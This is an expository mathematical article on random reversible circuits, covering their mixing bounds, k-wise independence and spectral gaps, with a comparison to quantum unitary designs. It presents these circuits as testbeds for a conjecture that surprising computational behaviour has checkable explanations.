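# Random reversible circuits and pseudorandomness as testbeds for explaining computation

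## Reversible circuits and the question they are used to test

A reversible circuit is a sequence of small operations on bits, each of which has an inverse. The whole circuit therefore has an inverse too, so different inputs always give different outputs, and the circuit computes a permutation, or rearrangement, of all possible inputs. Interest in these circuits first came from physics, because losing information implies losing energy and quantum systems evolve reversibly, as Shende, Prasad and colleagues point out in *Synthesis of Reversible Logic Circuits*. Cryptographers became interested because somebody with the key must be able to run a cipher backwards.

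Researchers now also use these circuits to study whether a computation that does something very unlikely must have an explanation in its structure that one person can write down and another can check.

Suppose a circuit on ten bits returns its first bit unchanged for every input. A random permutation of ten-bit strings would do this with a probability of about 2 in 10^307, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Often there is a simple one: no operation in the circuit acts on the first bit, which anyone can check by reading the list of operations. The hard cases are circuits that change the first bit many times, in no apparent pattern, yet always restore its original value by the end.

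The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that one carefully chosen kind of coincidence always has a checkable reason. The center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is looking for explanations of how trained neural networks perform so much better than random ones. Its researchers write that they might stop believing such explanations exist if the conjecture were refuted.

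### Wires, gates and a worked example

A wire carries one bit, a 0 or a 1. A gate takes the bits on a few wires and replaces them with new ones. The gate is reversible if it is a bijection, meaning that every output comes from exactly one input. An AND gate is not reversible, because three different inputs give the output 0. The standard reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three wires a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c exactly when a and b are both 1.

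| Input on a and b | Output abc if c starts as 0 | Output abc if c starts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 111 | 110 |

The gate changes only the inputs in the last row, swapping 110 with 111. A second Toffoli gate on the same wires swaps them back. The same family includes two simpler gates, NOT, which flips a single wire, and CNOT, which flips one wire if a second wire carries a 1.

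Gates on separate wires can act at the same time, and gates that do so form a layer. A circuit's depth is its number of layers, and its size is its number of gates.

Shende and colleagues give a circuit with three wires, x, y and z, and four gates. Here is what happens to two of its eight possible inputs.

| Gate | Starting from 010 | Starting from 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Toffoli: flip z if x and y are both 1 | 010 | 111 |
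| NOT on x | 110 | 011 |
| Toffoli: flip z if x and y are both 1 | 111 | 011 |
| NOT on x | 011 | 111 |

Over all eight inputs, the circuit swaps 010 with 011, swaps 110 with 111, and leaves the other four strings unchanged. A single CNOT gate that flips z whenever y is 1 would produce the same permutation. The change to z never depends on x, even though x helps control both Toffoli gates. This is because x has opposite values at the two gates, so exactly one of them flips z whenever y is 1. That explanation is complete, and anyone can check it against the list of gates. It is much less clear whether a circuit with thousands of gates and an equally surprising property must have a comparable explanation.

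### Random circuits

Calling a circuit's behaviour unlikely requires saying which circuits are ordinary. The mathematician Timothy Gowers introduced the usual random model in 1996. In this model, a circuit is built one gate at a time until it has the desired size. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires and applies a bijection chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three-bit strings.

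Random reversible circuits come in several variants. He and O'Donnell (2024), in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, consider gates that act only on three neighbouring wires, which are easier to build in hardware. They also define "brickwork" circuits, in which layers of such gates tile the wires, with random offsets between the layers. Some authors restrict the gates to those that flip one wire according to a function of two others, as the Toffoli gate does. For its conjecture, the Alignment Research Center suggests a circuit with 3n wires and n^2 layers. Each layer divides the wires at random into n groups of three and applies a random bijection to each group. For n = 10, this gives 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates.

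Each gate acts on three wires because two-wire gates can generate only affine permutations, as Gay, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*. In an affine permutation, every output bit is the exclusive-or of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. Only about 4 × 10^32 such permutations exist on ten wires, and n + 1 well-chosen inputs are enough to determine one on n wires completely, so two-wire circuits are too orderly to stand in for random permutations.

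Three-wire gates also have a mild limitation. On four or more wires, circuits of these gates can compute only even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. This is because each gate leaves at least one wire alone and acts the same way whether that wire holds a 0 or a 1, so the swaps that make up its action come in matching pairs. Half of all permutations are even, and circuits of three-wire gates can compute all of them. He and O'Donnell remark that the restriction plays no important role in their work, and it makes no difference to the arguments here.

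### Far more permutations than circuits

Reaching every even permutation takes very long circuits, because there are far more permutations than short circuits. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so they can be permuted in (2^n)! ways. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues, 2023) counts 8! bijections for each of the n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three wires. If b is the product of these two numbers, there are b^m circuits with m gates, which is less than (8! × n^3)^m.

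For n = 10, b is 4,838,400. There are about 10^668 circuits with 100 gates and about 10^2,640 permutations of the 1,024 strings, so 100-gate circuits reach at most one permutation in 10^1,971. The true share is smaller because many circuits compute the same permutation. For instance, inserting any gate followed by its inverse lengthens a circuit without changing what it computes.

The same arithmetic gives a minimum size that circuits must have before there are enough of them to cover all the permutations.

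| Wires | Digits in the number of permutations | Choices for one gate | Gates needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,640 | 4.8 million | 395 |
| 20 | 5.9 million | 46 million | about 760,000 |
| 30 | 9.2 billion | 164 million | about 1.1 billion |

The Alignment Research Center's model has 1,000 gates on 30 wires, about a millionth of the minimum. For n wires, the minimum grows in proportion to 2^n × n / log n. Wu and Li (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Synthesis of Reversible Circuits*, gave an algorithm that builds any permutation with at most a constant multiple of that number, using a gate library that includes some quantum gates.

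A short random circuit is thus very different from a uniformly random permutation. In a circuit of 100 random gates on ten wires, the probability that no gate touches the first wire is 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10^16. This is about 290 orders of magnitude larger than the probability that a uniformly random permutation preserves the first bit, which is about 2 in 10^307. One should therefore expect many of the short circuits that preserve the first bit to do so for a simple structural reason. This gives some support to the idea that coincidences have explanations, but it leaves open whether all of them do.

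### What "behaves like a random permutation" can mean

If short circuits miss almost every permutation, the claim that they behave like random ones needs a more careful statement. The usual yardstick is statistical distance, also called total variation distance. Brodsky and Hoory (2018), in *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better*, give it in two equivalent forms. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

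d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(ω) − q(ω)| = the maximum over events A of p(A) − q(A).

The sum is over all outcomes ω. The right-hand form is easier to interpret, as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. Distance 0 means the distributions are identical, and distance 1 means some event is certain under one and impossible under the other.

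Random 100-gate circuits on ten wires produce a distribution over permutations that is at statistical distance almost exactly 1 from uniform, because a uniformly random permutation has at most a 1 in 10^1,971 chance of being one that 100 gates can compute. The comparison becomes useful only when it covers less of the permutation. Gay and colleagues fix k distinct inputs and look at the joint distribution of their k outputs. A random circuit is ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for every choice of the k inputs, this distribution is within statistical distance ε of the one a uniformly random permutation would give. With k = 2 and ten wires, all 1,047,552 ordered pairs of distinct outputs must be close to equally likely. Finding how many gates this takes is a mixing problem.

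A counting argument also limits k. For any fixed list of 230 inputs, 100-gate circuits on ten wires can produce fewer than one in a hundred billion of the possible lists of outputs. An observer with unlimited time could therefore check every circuit against the observed outputs and tell a circuit from a random permutation almost without error.

Such an observer is unrealistic, so cryptographers limit how long the observer can compute. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Trying every input to a circuit takes longer than this, because the number of inputs doubles with each added wire and reaches about 10^30 at 100 wires. A pseudorandom permutation is an efficiently computable random permutation that no polynomial-time algorithm with query access can tell from a uniformly random one, except with a negligible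 advantage. Query access, or black-box access, means that the algorithm can submit inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the gates.

That proviso is essential, because anyone who has the list of gates knows immediately that the permutation has a short circuit, which almost no permutation does. They can also easily invert the circuit by running the gates in reverse order, with each replaced by its inverse. The question about explanations arises when the investigator has this complete description and may still not know why the circuit does what it does.

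### Short certificates

The complexity classes NP and coNP partly explain how a circuit can remain puzzling to someone who has all of it. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. It belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has one. Neither definition guarantees that the certificate is easy to find.

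Deciding whether a circuit always preserves its first bit is in coNP, because if it does not, a single input on which the bit changes is a certificate that one run of the circuit can confirm. If the circuit does always preserve the bit, a table of all 2^n inputs and outputs would prove it, but the table is far too long. Some circuits have a shorter proof, such as the observation that no gate touches the first wire, but nobody knows a form of short proof that covers every case.

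Deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation has the same character. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that this problem is as hard as any in coNP, even for circuits built from common gates such as the Toffoli gate. If every pair of equivalent circuits had a short certificate of equivalence, every problem in coNP would have short certificates for its "yes" answers too, and NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ. Proving that they do would also prove that NP differs from P, the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The P versus NP problem was still open in late November 2026, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported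 that Anthropic and OpenAI had produced proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, a few days earlier.

The Alignment Research Center's conjecture concerns explanations that make a surprising property of a circuit plausible, and that a checker may occasionally accept in error. This is weaker than expecting a short proof of every fact about every circuit, which would be rash.

### What makes a good testbed

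A method for detecting or explaining unusual behaviour needs test cases, but most computations make poor ones, often because they lack a known baseline of ordinary behaviour. The Alignment Research Center first tried to state its conjecture for ordinary Boolean circuits with a single output bit, taking "outputs 1 on every input" as the coincidence. Under some of the most natural random models, however, this behaviour is common, since most deep circuits compute a constant function. This happens because ordinary gates can merge different inputs, and inputs that have merged completely never separate again. Reversible gates never merge inputs, and the uniformly random permutation provides a baseline whose probabilities can be calculated by simple counting. This baseline is an idealisation for short circuits, as the counts above show, but its errors can be studied mathematically.

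The tester also has to know the right answer. Working it out from a finished circuit may be infeasible, for the reasons Jordan's theorem illustrates, so it is better to build the answer in. For example, a random circuit followed by its inverse returns every input unchanged. Anyone who compares the two halves will see this, but Chamon and colleagues study a way to disguise it by repeatedly replacing short sequences of gates with different sequences that compute the same thing. The tester can then adjust the test's difficulty by changing the amount of disguise, as well as the numbers of wires and gates. With ten wires, the tester can run a circuit on all 1,024 inputs and check every answer a method gives about its outputs, before moving to sizes where exhaustive checking is no longer practical.

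Finally, random sampling must not be enough to answer the question. The center's early version failed this requirement too, because a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs, accept if every output was 1, and be right about nearly all random circuits without any insight into their structure. Differences between reversible circuits can be much harder to find by sampling. Brodsky and Hoory draw on a construction that cycles just three strings, leaves all the others fixed, and uses a number of gates proportional to n. If it is appended to a circuit on 100 wires, the chance that a million random inputs include one whose output has changed is about 2 in 10^24.

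## How fast random reversible circuits mix

A short random circuit can imitate a random permutation on only a limited number of inputs, so the useful question is how many gates it needs to do this on k inputs at once. Let g be the permutation that a random circuit computes, and let U be the uniform distribution over lists of k distinct n-bit strings. The number of such lists is

M = 2^n × (2^n − 1) × … × (2^n − k + 1),

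which is at most 2^(nk). In these terms, ε-approximate k-wise independence requires that, for all distinct inputs x₁, …, x_k,

d((g(x₁), …, g(x_k)), U) ≤ ε,

where d is the statistical distance.

Under this definition, the observer chooses all k inputs before seeing any output. An observer who chose each input after seeing the earlier outputs might notice more. Gay and colleagues cite Maurer and Pietrzak's remedy of running one random circuit followed by the inverse of another. Approximate 2-wise independence is enough to protect a cipher against differential attacks, in which a codebreaker enters pairs of inputs with a chosen difference and looks for patterns in the differences between the outputs. Approximate k-wise independence for larger k protects against more elaborate versions of this attack.

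### From a circuit to a random walk

One can track just the k strings as they pass through the circuit, rather than the whole permutation. The strings form a table with k rows and n columns, one string per row. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen columns and applies the same bijection to the three bits in every row. The rows start out distinct and stay distinct because the gates are reversible. Since the gates are independent, the table takes a random walk among the M possible tables. The circuit is approximately k-wise independent once the table's distribution barely depends on where the walk started.

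Mixing is slow when the strings agree on many wires. For example, 0110 and 0111 differ only on the fourth wire. A gate on the first three wires maps 011 to the same three bits in both strings, so they continue to differ only on the fourth wire until a gate acts on that wire.

Let P be the matrix whose entry P(x, y) is the probability that one random gate turns table x into table y. P is symmetric because a gate and its inverse are equally likely. It therefore leaves the uniform distribution u over tables unchanged, so u is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1. The spectral gap γ is one minus the largest absolute value among the remaining eigenvalues.

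If p₀ is the distribution that puts all its weight on the starting table, the distribution after m gates satisfies

p_m − u = P^m (p₀ − u).

The entries of p₀ − u add up to zero, so this vector has no component along u, and each application of P multiplies its length by at most 1 − γ. Its initial length is less than 1. The statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that sum is at most √M times the length. Hence

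d(p_m, u) ≤ ½ √M (1 − γ)^m ≤ ½ × 2^(nk/2) × e^(−γm),

and the distance is at most ε as soon as

m ≥ (0.35nk + ln(1/(2ε))) / γ.

The circuit needs (nk + log(1/ε))/γ gates, up to constants. The nk term appears because the walk starts at a single table and has to spread over nearly 2^(nk) tables.

A few more gates give a stronger guarantee. No entry of P^m differs from 1/M by more than (1 − γ)^m, so after (0.69nk + ln(1/ε))/γ gates every list of outputs has a probability between (1 − ε)/M and (1 + ε)/M. This kind of error is called multiplicative, and bounding it helps in judging coincidences. Suppose four chosen inputs to a circuit on 100 wires all keep their first 50 bits. A random permutation does this with a probability of about 2^(−200). If we know only that the statistical distance is at most 1%, random circuits could do it 1% of the time, which is too often to count as a coincidence.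 A multiplicative error of at most 1% guarantees that the probability is within 1% of its value for a random permutation.

### An example with ten wires

For a single string on ten wires, the gap is exactly 0.3. A uniformly random bijection replaces the three bits it acts on with fresh random bits. The feature that fades most slowly is the value of a single bit, because each gate leaves that bit untouched with probability 0.7. For an error of 1%, the formula above gives (3.47 + 3.91)/0.3, which rounds up to 25 gates. An exact calculation of the statistical distance gives 14, so the spectral bound is too high by a factor of less than two.

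With two strings the gap is smaller. If the strings differ in one bit, the next gate touches that bit's wire with probability 0.3. The strings then differ on the gate's three wires in one of seven equally likely patterns, three of which contain a single difference. The pair therefore stops being a one-bit pair with probability 0.3 × 4/7, or about 0.17. One-bit pairs make up about 1% of all pairs, and because the walk leaves this small set with a probability of only about 0.17 per step, its gap is at most 0.173.

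The same argument shows that the gap on n wires is at most about 1.7/n. Brodsky and Hoory observe that the gap never grows with k, because deleting a row from the table leaves the walk for k − 1 strings. The gap is therefore at most of order 1/n for every k ≥ 2, so the conversion formula cannot give fewer than about n²k gates.

### The first polynomial bounds

Gowers proved in 1996 that the gap is at least one over a polynomial in n and k. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) restates this as a bound of about n³k(n² + k)(n³ + k) gates. The polynomial is very large, but Gowers's was the first proof that a number of gates polynomial in n and k is enough. The 2026 paper adds that his further conjecture, about computationally limited observers, is still wide open.

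The proof uses canonical paths. For every pair of tables, it fixes a route from the first to the second that changes the table one gate at a time, then shows that no single step lies on too many routes. This bounds the gap from below, because a walk with a small gap has a bottleneck, where many routes must share a few steps. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff used the same technique to raise the lower bound on the gap to about 1/(n²k²), which lowers the bound on the number of gates to about n³k³.

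Brodsky and Hoory obtained a gap of order 1/(n²k) indirectly, by comparing the circuit with a simpler walk. Each step of that walk replaces one of the k strings with a random new string different from the others. This walk is easy to analyse, and its gap is of order 1/k. They then had to imitate each of its steps with gates. To change a string x into y without disturbing the others, one can cycle x, y and a randomly chosen third string z, which takes order n gates. They randomised this construction so that the intermediate strings look random too, and no gate is used much more often than average. Imitating the walk this way reduces the gap by a factor of n². One factor of n comes from the length of each gate sequence, and the other from the number of places in the sequence where a given gate might occur.

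Their result holds for every k up to 2^n − 2, whereas the earlier arguments cover k only up to 2^(n/2) or less. For the largest k, they used a different simple walk that cycles three random strings at each step.

Brodsky and Hoory also found a way to use fewer gates when k is at most 2^(n/50). They divided about half the wires into blocks of roughly 10(log k + log n) wires each, and called a list of k strings generic if the strings all differ from one another within every block. After slightly more than n gates, the list is almost certainly generic, and it is likely to stay generic for a long time. The troublesome lists, whose strings agree almost everywhere, then hardly matter. The resulting bound is about n²k² log(1/ε) gates. This improves on the bound from the gap by a factor of about n for moderate errors, but the factor of log(1/ε) makes it worse when ε is as small as 2^(−nk).

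Brodsky and Hoory's gates flip one wire according to a random function of two others. Their bound on the gap also covers Gowers's model, because allowing every bijection on the three wires cannot make the gap smaller.

### Gates on neighbouring wires

He and O'Donnell raised the lower bound on the gap to about 1/(nk) for gates on any three wires, and also studied gates that act only on neighbouring wires. Gay and colleagues, including He and O'Donnell, merged this work into a longer paper in 2025 and added circuits laid out on grids.

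Their main idea is to compare a random permutation on some of the wires with independent coin flips. Choose a set S of wires and apply the same random permutation to the bits on S in each of the k strings. If the strings are all different on S, their new values there are k distinct random values. Replacing every bit on S with an independent coin flip gives nearly the same result, except that two values may coincide. With four strings and 20 wires in S, the statistical distance between the two results is less than 6 in a million. Coin flips are easy to analyse because flipping coins on S and then on a second set T erases the original strings if S and T together cover all the wires.

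So applying two random permutations to large, overlapping sets of wires is close to applying one random permutation to all of them. This approximation fails for lists in which some strings agree on S, but such lists are rare and the walk soon leaves them. A lemma by Nachtergaele, originally about chains of quantum particles, then extends the bound on the gap from few wires to many. It applies because averaging over gates at different positions on a line has the same mathematical form as adding up the energies of neighbouring particles. Brodsky and Hoory's theorem provides the starting point, a bound on the gap when n is of order log k.

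One random gate on three neighbouring wires has a gap of about 1/(nk), and a brickwork layer has a gap of about 1/k. The conversion formula then gives a depth of about nk² on a line for an error of 2^(−nk).

A circuit whose wires are arranged in a line needs at least about n/2 layers to mix. Each gate spreads a bit's influence by at most two wires, so in a shallower circuit the first input bit has no effect on the last output bit. Two inputs that differ only in their first bit would then always give outputs with the same last bit, whereas under a random permutation the last bits match slightly less than half the time. Such circuits are far from even 2-wise independent, so the factor of n in the depth is unavoidable.

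Arranging the wires in a square shortens the distance between them to about √n. Gay and colleagues apply independent one-dimensional circuits to all the rows of the square at once, then to all the columns, and repeat this about k log k times, ending with the rows. The total depth is about √n × k³, with an error of 2^(−k√n), as long as k is at most exponential in √n.

The conversion formula cannot prove this, because the gap is at most 1, so the formula always gives a bound of at least the order of nk steps. Gay and colleagues instead bounded the statistical distance directly. Permuting the rows alone is not enough, because if the k strings differ only in one row of the square, they still agree in every other row afterward. The column step spreads the difference to other rows. Because the first few steps already scatter the strings widely, the calculation doesn't have to assume the worst possible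 starting distribution at every later step. This reduces the factor lost in converting vector length to statistical distance from about 2^(nk) to about 2^(k√n), ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

The construction extends to lattices of D dimensions, with a depth proportional to n^(1/D) for fixed D and k.

### Using entropy instead of variance

In *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities*, Gretta, He and Pelecanos (2024) got below n²k gates for moderate errors by measuring progress with entropy instead of variance. A spectral gap controls the variance of the walk's probabilities relative to the uniform distribution. This variance is about M at the start, when all the weight is on one table, so reducing it by a constant factor per step takes a number of steps proportional to log M, or about nk. Entropy measures the same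 concentration in missing bits of randomness. At most nk bits are missing at the start, so reducing that number by a constant factor per step takes only about log(nk) steps.

The log-Sobolev constant α measures how quickly the entropy falls. It is the smallest value of

E(√f, √f) / Ent(f)

over all non-constant, non-negative functions f on the tables. With all M tables equally likely, the numerator is

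E(√f, √f) = (1/(2M)) Σ P(x, y) (√f(x) − √f(y))²,

where the sum is over all pairs of tables, so it records how much √f changes across a single gate. The denominator Ent(f) is the average of f ln(f/f̄), where f̄ is the mean of f. The number of gates needed is then of order

(log log M + log(1/ε)) / α.

For 1,000 wires and k = 4, the natural logarithm of M is about 2,770, and the logarithm of that is about 8.

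Log-Sobolev constants are usually harder to bound than spectral gaps. Gretta and colleagues first considered a walk that picks one of the k strings and gives it a uniformly random value. If another string already has that value, the two strings swap values. The chain rule for entropy splits the missing randomness of the list into a part for one string and a part for the other k − 1. The second part belongs to the same kind of walk with one fewer string, so induction on k gives a bound of order 1/(nk) on the log-Sobolev constant.

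Brodsky and Hoory's method of imitating such steps with gates then gives α at least of order 1/(n³k) for the circuit itself, so about n³k log(1/ε) gates are enough. Considering only generic lists removes two factors of n, which reduces the bound to about nk log(1/ε) gates for k up to 2^(n/50).

### A gap that does not shrink with k

Chen, Haah and colleagues (2024) proved in *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* that the gap is at least of order 1/n³ for every k. All previous lower bounds had shrunk as k grew.

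Chen and colleagues started from a group theory result that Kassabov found in 2007. He constructed a set of permutations, whose number does not grow with n, such that a walk taking random steps from the set has a gap bounded away from zero on all the even permutations. The same walk on lists of k strings has a gap at least as large, so the bound does not depend on k. It was not obvious that short circuits could carry out these permutations, but Chen and colleagues showed that each one takes a number of NOT, CNOT and Toffoli gates proportional to n. They then replaced the prescribed sequences of gates with random gates, and used tools from quantum physics to show that this reduces the gap by at most a polynomial factor in n.

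To improve the dependence on n, they proved that two random permutations on overlapping sets of wires combine into a nearly random permutation on the union of those sets, a result much like the theorem behind the line circuits. Applying this repeatedly raises the gap to about 1/n, up to powers of log(nk), for k up to a constant times 2^(n/6.1). By the one-bit-pair argument, this gap is the best possible apart from the logarithmic factors. About n²k gates are then enough, even for a multiplicative error as small as 2^(−nk).

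The table leaves out constant factors and powers of log n and log k. A dash means the result bounds only the number of gates.

| Result | Wires a gate may join | Gates | Depth | Range of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | any three | n³k(n² + k)(n³ + k) | – | below 2^(n/2) |
| Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff | any three | n³k³ | – | up to about 2^(n/4) |
| Brodsky and Hoory | any three | n²k(nk + log(1/ε)) | – | up to 2^n − 2 |
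| Gay and colleagues | any three | nk(nk + log(1/ε)) | – | up to 2^n − 2 |
| Gay and colleagues | neighbours on a line | n²k² | nk² | up to 2^n − 2 |
| Gay and colleagues | neighbours on a square grid | n^1.5 × k³ | n^0.5 × k³ | up to 2^(c√n) |
| Gretta and colleagues | any three | nk log(1/ε) | – | up to 2^(n/50) |
| Chen and colleagues | any three | n(nk + log(1/ε)) | – | up to about 2^(n/6.1) |
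| Chen and colleagues | any three | n³(nk + log(1/ε)) | – | every k |

For 1,000 wires, k = 4 and an error of 1%, the expressions for circuits whose gates can act on any three wires give 4 × 10^24 for Gowers, 16 billion for Brodsky and Hoory, 16 million for Gay and colleagues, 4 million for Chen and colleagues and about 27,000 for Gretta and colleagues. The expressions leave out some factors, so these figures are useful for comparing rates of growth but not as actual gate counts.

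If the error has to be 2^(−nk), Chen and colleagues' bound becomes the smaller of the last two. It remains about n²k, while Gretta and colleagues' becomes about n²k². Coincidences are by definition improbable, so Chen and colleagues' result is more useful for judging them.

In 2026, progress on classical circuits came from structured steps rather than better bounds for random gates. *(Almost) quadruply optimal unitary designs in 1D* (2026) gives constant-depth circuits, on a line of wires joined at its ends, that generate the even permutations with a constant gap. A random sequence of these circuits would need depth about nk to mix, compared with nk² for random brickwork. But each step is drawn from a short list of specially designed circuits, so the result does not show that random gates on a line mix equally fast.

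Chen and colleagues expect their methods to give a gap of about 1/n for a brickwork layer of random reversible gates, which would improve on Gay and colleagues' 1/k only when k is larger than n. Baer and Haah proved in *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap* (2026) that the gap is constant for random quantum gates in a brickwork pattern. In September 2026, *Optimal Scaling of Unitary Design Formation in U(1)-Symmetric Random Circuits*, which needs random permutations, still relied on the bounds for lines, grids and three-dimensional lattices, with the same ranges of k.

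### How many gates are unavoidable

Counting circuits gives a lower limit for any k. With b choices for each gate, m gates can turn a fixed list of inputs into at most b^m lists of outputs. The circuit is certain to produce one of these lists, and a random permutation does so with a probability of at most b^m/M. The statistical distance is therefore at least 1 − b^m/M, and it can be as small as ε only if

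m ≥ log((1 − ε)M) / log b.

For gates on any three wires, b is about 6,720n³. When k is well below 2^(n/2), the lower bound is about nk/(3 log₂ n + 12.7) gates. So if the error is small and fixed, Gretta and colleagues' upper bound is within a factor polynomial in log n and log k of the best possible.

A different argument covers very small errors. With probability (1 − 3/n)^m, none of m random gates touches the first wire, and the first output bit equals the first input bit. Otherwise the output bit is a fair coin flip. The circuit therefore preserves the first bit more than half the time, with an excess of (1 − 3/n)^m/2, and getting this excess below ε takes about (n/3) ln(1/(2ε)) gates. On 1,000 wires with an error of 1%, this is about 1,300 gates, far more than the 94 that the counting argument gives for k = 4. With ε = 2^(−nk), it is about 0.23n²k, which matches Chen and colleagues'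 bound apart from logarithms. A gap of up to a factor of about k remains for errors between 1% and 2^(−nk). At an error of 2^(−n), the best upper bounds are about n²k, while the lower limits are about n² and nk/log n.

On a line, the known bounds are further apart. Each layer of a circuit with a fixed pattern has about 5.1n bits of random choice, so the circuit needs at least about k/5 layers. It also needs at least n/2 layers for influence to spread across the line. Random brickwork circuits are proven to mix in about nk² layers.

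The same counting applies to the Alignment Research Center's suggested circuit, which has 30 wires and 100 layers. There are about 2^213 ways to choose one layer, so there are at most about 2^21,306 ways to choose the circuit. For any fixed list of 711 inputs, fewer than one in ten million of the possible lists of outputs can occur, so the circuit is far from 711-wise independent. The bounds in the table do not apply to it directly, because each layer divides the wires at random into groups of three, but they make it plausible that, on a small number of inputs, such a circuit behaves very much like a random permutation.

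The center's conjecture concerns a property of exponentially many inputs at once, as does the example of a circuit that always preserves its first bit. Approximate k-wise independence for a k that large would take exponentially many gates, so none of the mixing theorems can be used to determine how often a circuit of practical size has such a property.

### Gates that never mix

All these bounds assume that the gates can map any list of k strings to any other. If they cannot, the gap is zero and adding more gates does not help.

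With Toffoli gates alone, a random circuit can fail to mix even a single input. A Toffoli gate changes a string only if at least two of its bits are 1, so every circuit of Toffoli gates leaves the all-zeros string and the n strings with a single 1 unchanged. The output for the all-zeros input is at a statistical distance of 1 − 2^(−n) from uniform, however long the circuit. Adding CNOT gates lets the circuit change the strings with a single 1, but not the all-zeros string. NOT gates can change it, and Brodsky and Hoory's gates include them as the case where the gate's function is always 1.

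Random circuits of two-wire gates are not 4-wise independent, because they compute only affine permutations. When the fourth input is the exclusive-or of three distinct inputs, an affine permutation always makes the fourth output the exclusive-or of the other three, whereas a uniformly random permutation does so with probability 1/(2^n − 3). No test on three inputs can detect this difference in a long enough circuit, because two-wire gates generate all the affine permutations, as *Explicit Matrices over Z_2 with CNOT and Row Complexity 4n-o(n)* (2026) proves, and a uniformly random affine permutation is exactly 3-wise independent.

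Circuits of three-wire gates on four or more wires produce only even permutations, but this restriction has no effect on k-wise independence until k reaches 2^n − 1. Once the outputs for all but two inputs are fixed, the remaining two outputs can be assigned in two ways, one of which makes the permutation even and the other odd. Every list of 2^n − 2 distinct outputs is therefore compatible with exactly one even permutation, so a uniformly random even permutation is exactly k-wise independent for every k up to 2^n − 2. This is why Brodsky and Hoory's theorem stops there. An odd permutation can still be implemented by adding a spare wire, because each swap then occurs once for each value of that wire, which makes the overall permutation even.

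## Random quantum circuits, unitary designs and incompressibility

Several mixing bounds for reversible circuits use methods that physicists developed for random quantum circuits. Mixing means nearly the same thing in both settings, and it implies that a long random circuit almost never has a much shorter equivalent.

### Qubits, unitaries and the Haar distribution

The state of n qubits is a list of 2^n complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each n-bit string. Measuring the qubits gives each string with probability equal to the squared absolute value of its amplitude, so these squares add up to 1. A quantum gate multiplies the list by a unitary matrix, which is an invertible matrix that keeps this total at 1. A reversible circuit is the special case in which the matrix only rearranges the amplitudes. Two-qubit gates are enough to build every unitary, whereas reversible circuits need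 three-bit gates.

Unitary matrices form a continuum, so the Haar distribution replaces the uniform distribution over permutations. It is the only distribution over unitaries that stays the same when every matrix is multiplied by any fixed unitary, as Haferkamp (2023) explains in *Randomness and complexity in random complex quantum systems*. Each gate in a random quantum circuit is a random sample from the Haar distribution on two-qubit unitaries. The gates act on random pairs of qubits, or on neighbouring pairs in a brickwork pattern.

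Short quantum circuits can implement almost none of the possible unitaries, just as short reversible circuits can implement almost none of the possible permutations. Up to an overall phase, which no measurement can detect, a unitary on ten qubits has 4^10 − 1 = 1,048,575 free parameters, and a two-qubit gate has 15. Reaching every unitary on ten qubits therefore takes at least 69,905 two-qubit gates. As with permutations, a useful comparison with the Haar distribution has to be limited, here to experiments that use the circuit t times.

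### Moments and designs

The moment operator of a random unitary U is

M_t = E[U^(⊗t) ⊗ Ū^(⊗t)],

where Ū is U with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate, and ⊗t means t copies side by side. Its entries are the averages of all products of t entries of U and t entries of Ū. The probability of any outcome in an experiment that uses U t times is a combination of these averages. A distribution is an exact unitary t-design if its M_t equals that of the Haar distribution, and t uses then reveal no difference between the two.

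For a random permutation, let P be the matrix that rearranges the 2^n strings. The corresponding operator is E[P^(⊗t)], and each entry is the probability that the permutation sends t given inputs to t given outputs. The distribution is t-wise independent exactly when this operator equals the one for a uniformly random permutation, so t corresponds to k for reversible circuits.

The quantum spectral gap is

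γ = 1 − ‖M_t − M_t(Haar)‖,

where the second operator belongs to the Haar distribution and the norm is the largest singular value. As before, a larger gap means faster mixing.

Clifford unitaries form a finite group, ignoring overall phases, and are a quantum counterpart of affine permutations. A random Clifford unitary is an exact 3-design but not a 4-design, and a classical computer can simulate Clifford circuits efficiently, so a design can be easy to distinguish from Haar randomness. Haferkamp and collaborators found that adding about t^4 non-Clifford single-qubit gates turns a random Clifford circuit into an approximate t-design. This number does not depend on the number of qubits n, provided that n is larger than about t².

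Approximate designs come in a weaker and a stronger form. An additive error of ε limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ from its Haar value when an experimenter applies U to t systems in parallel. A multiplicative error of ε keeps every such probability between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times that value. Chen and colleagues point out that additive error is not enough when the experimenter chooses later inputs after seeing earlier outputs. Additive error, like statistical distance, also gives little information about rare events.

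| | Reversible circuits | Quantum circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | uniformly random permutation | Haar-random unitary |
| Limited comparison | k-wise independence | unitary t-design |
| Additive error | statistical distance between lists of k outputs | change in the probability of any outcome of t parallel uses |
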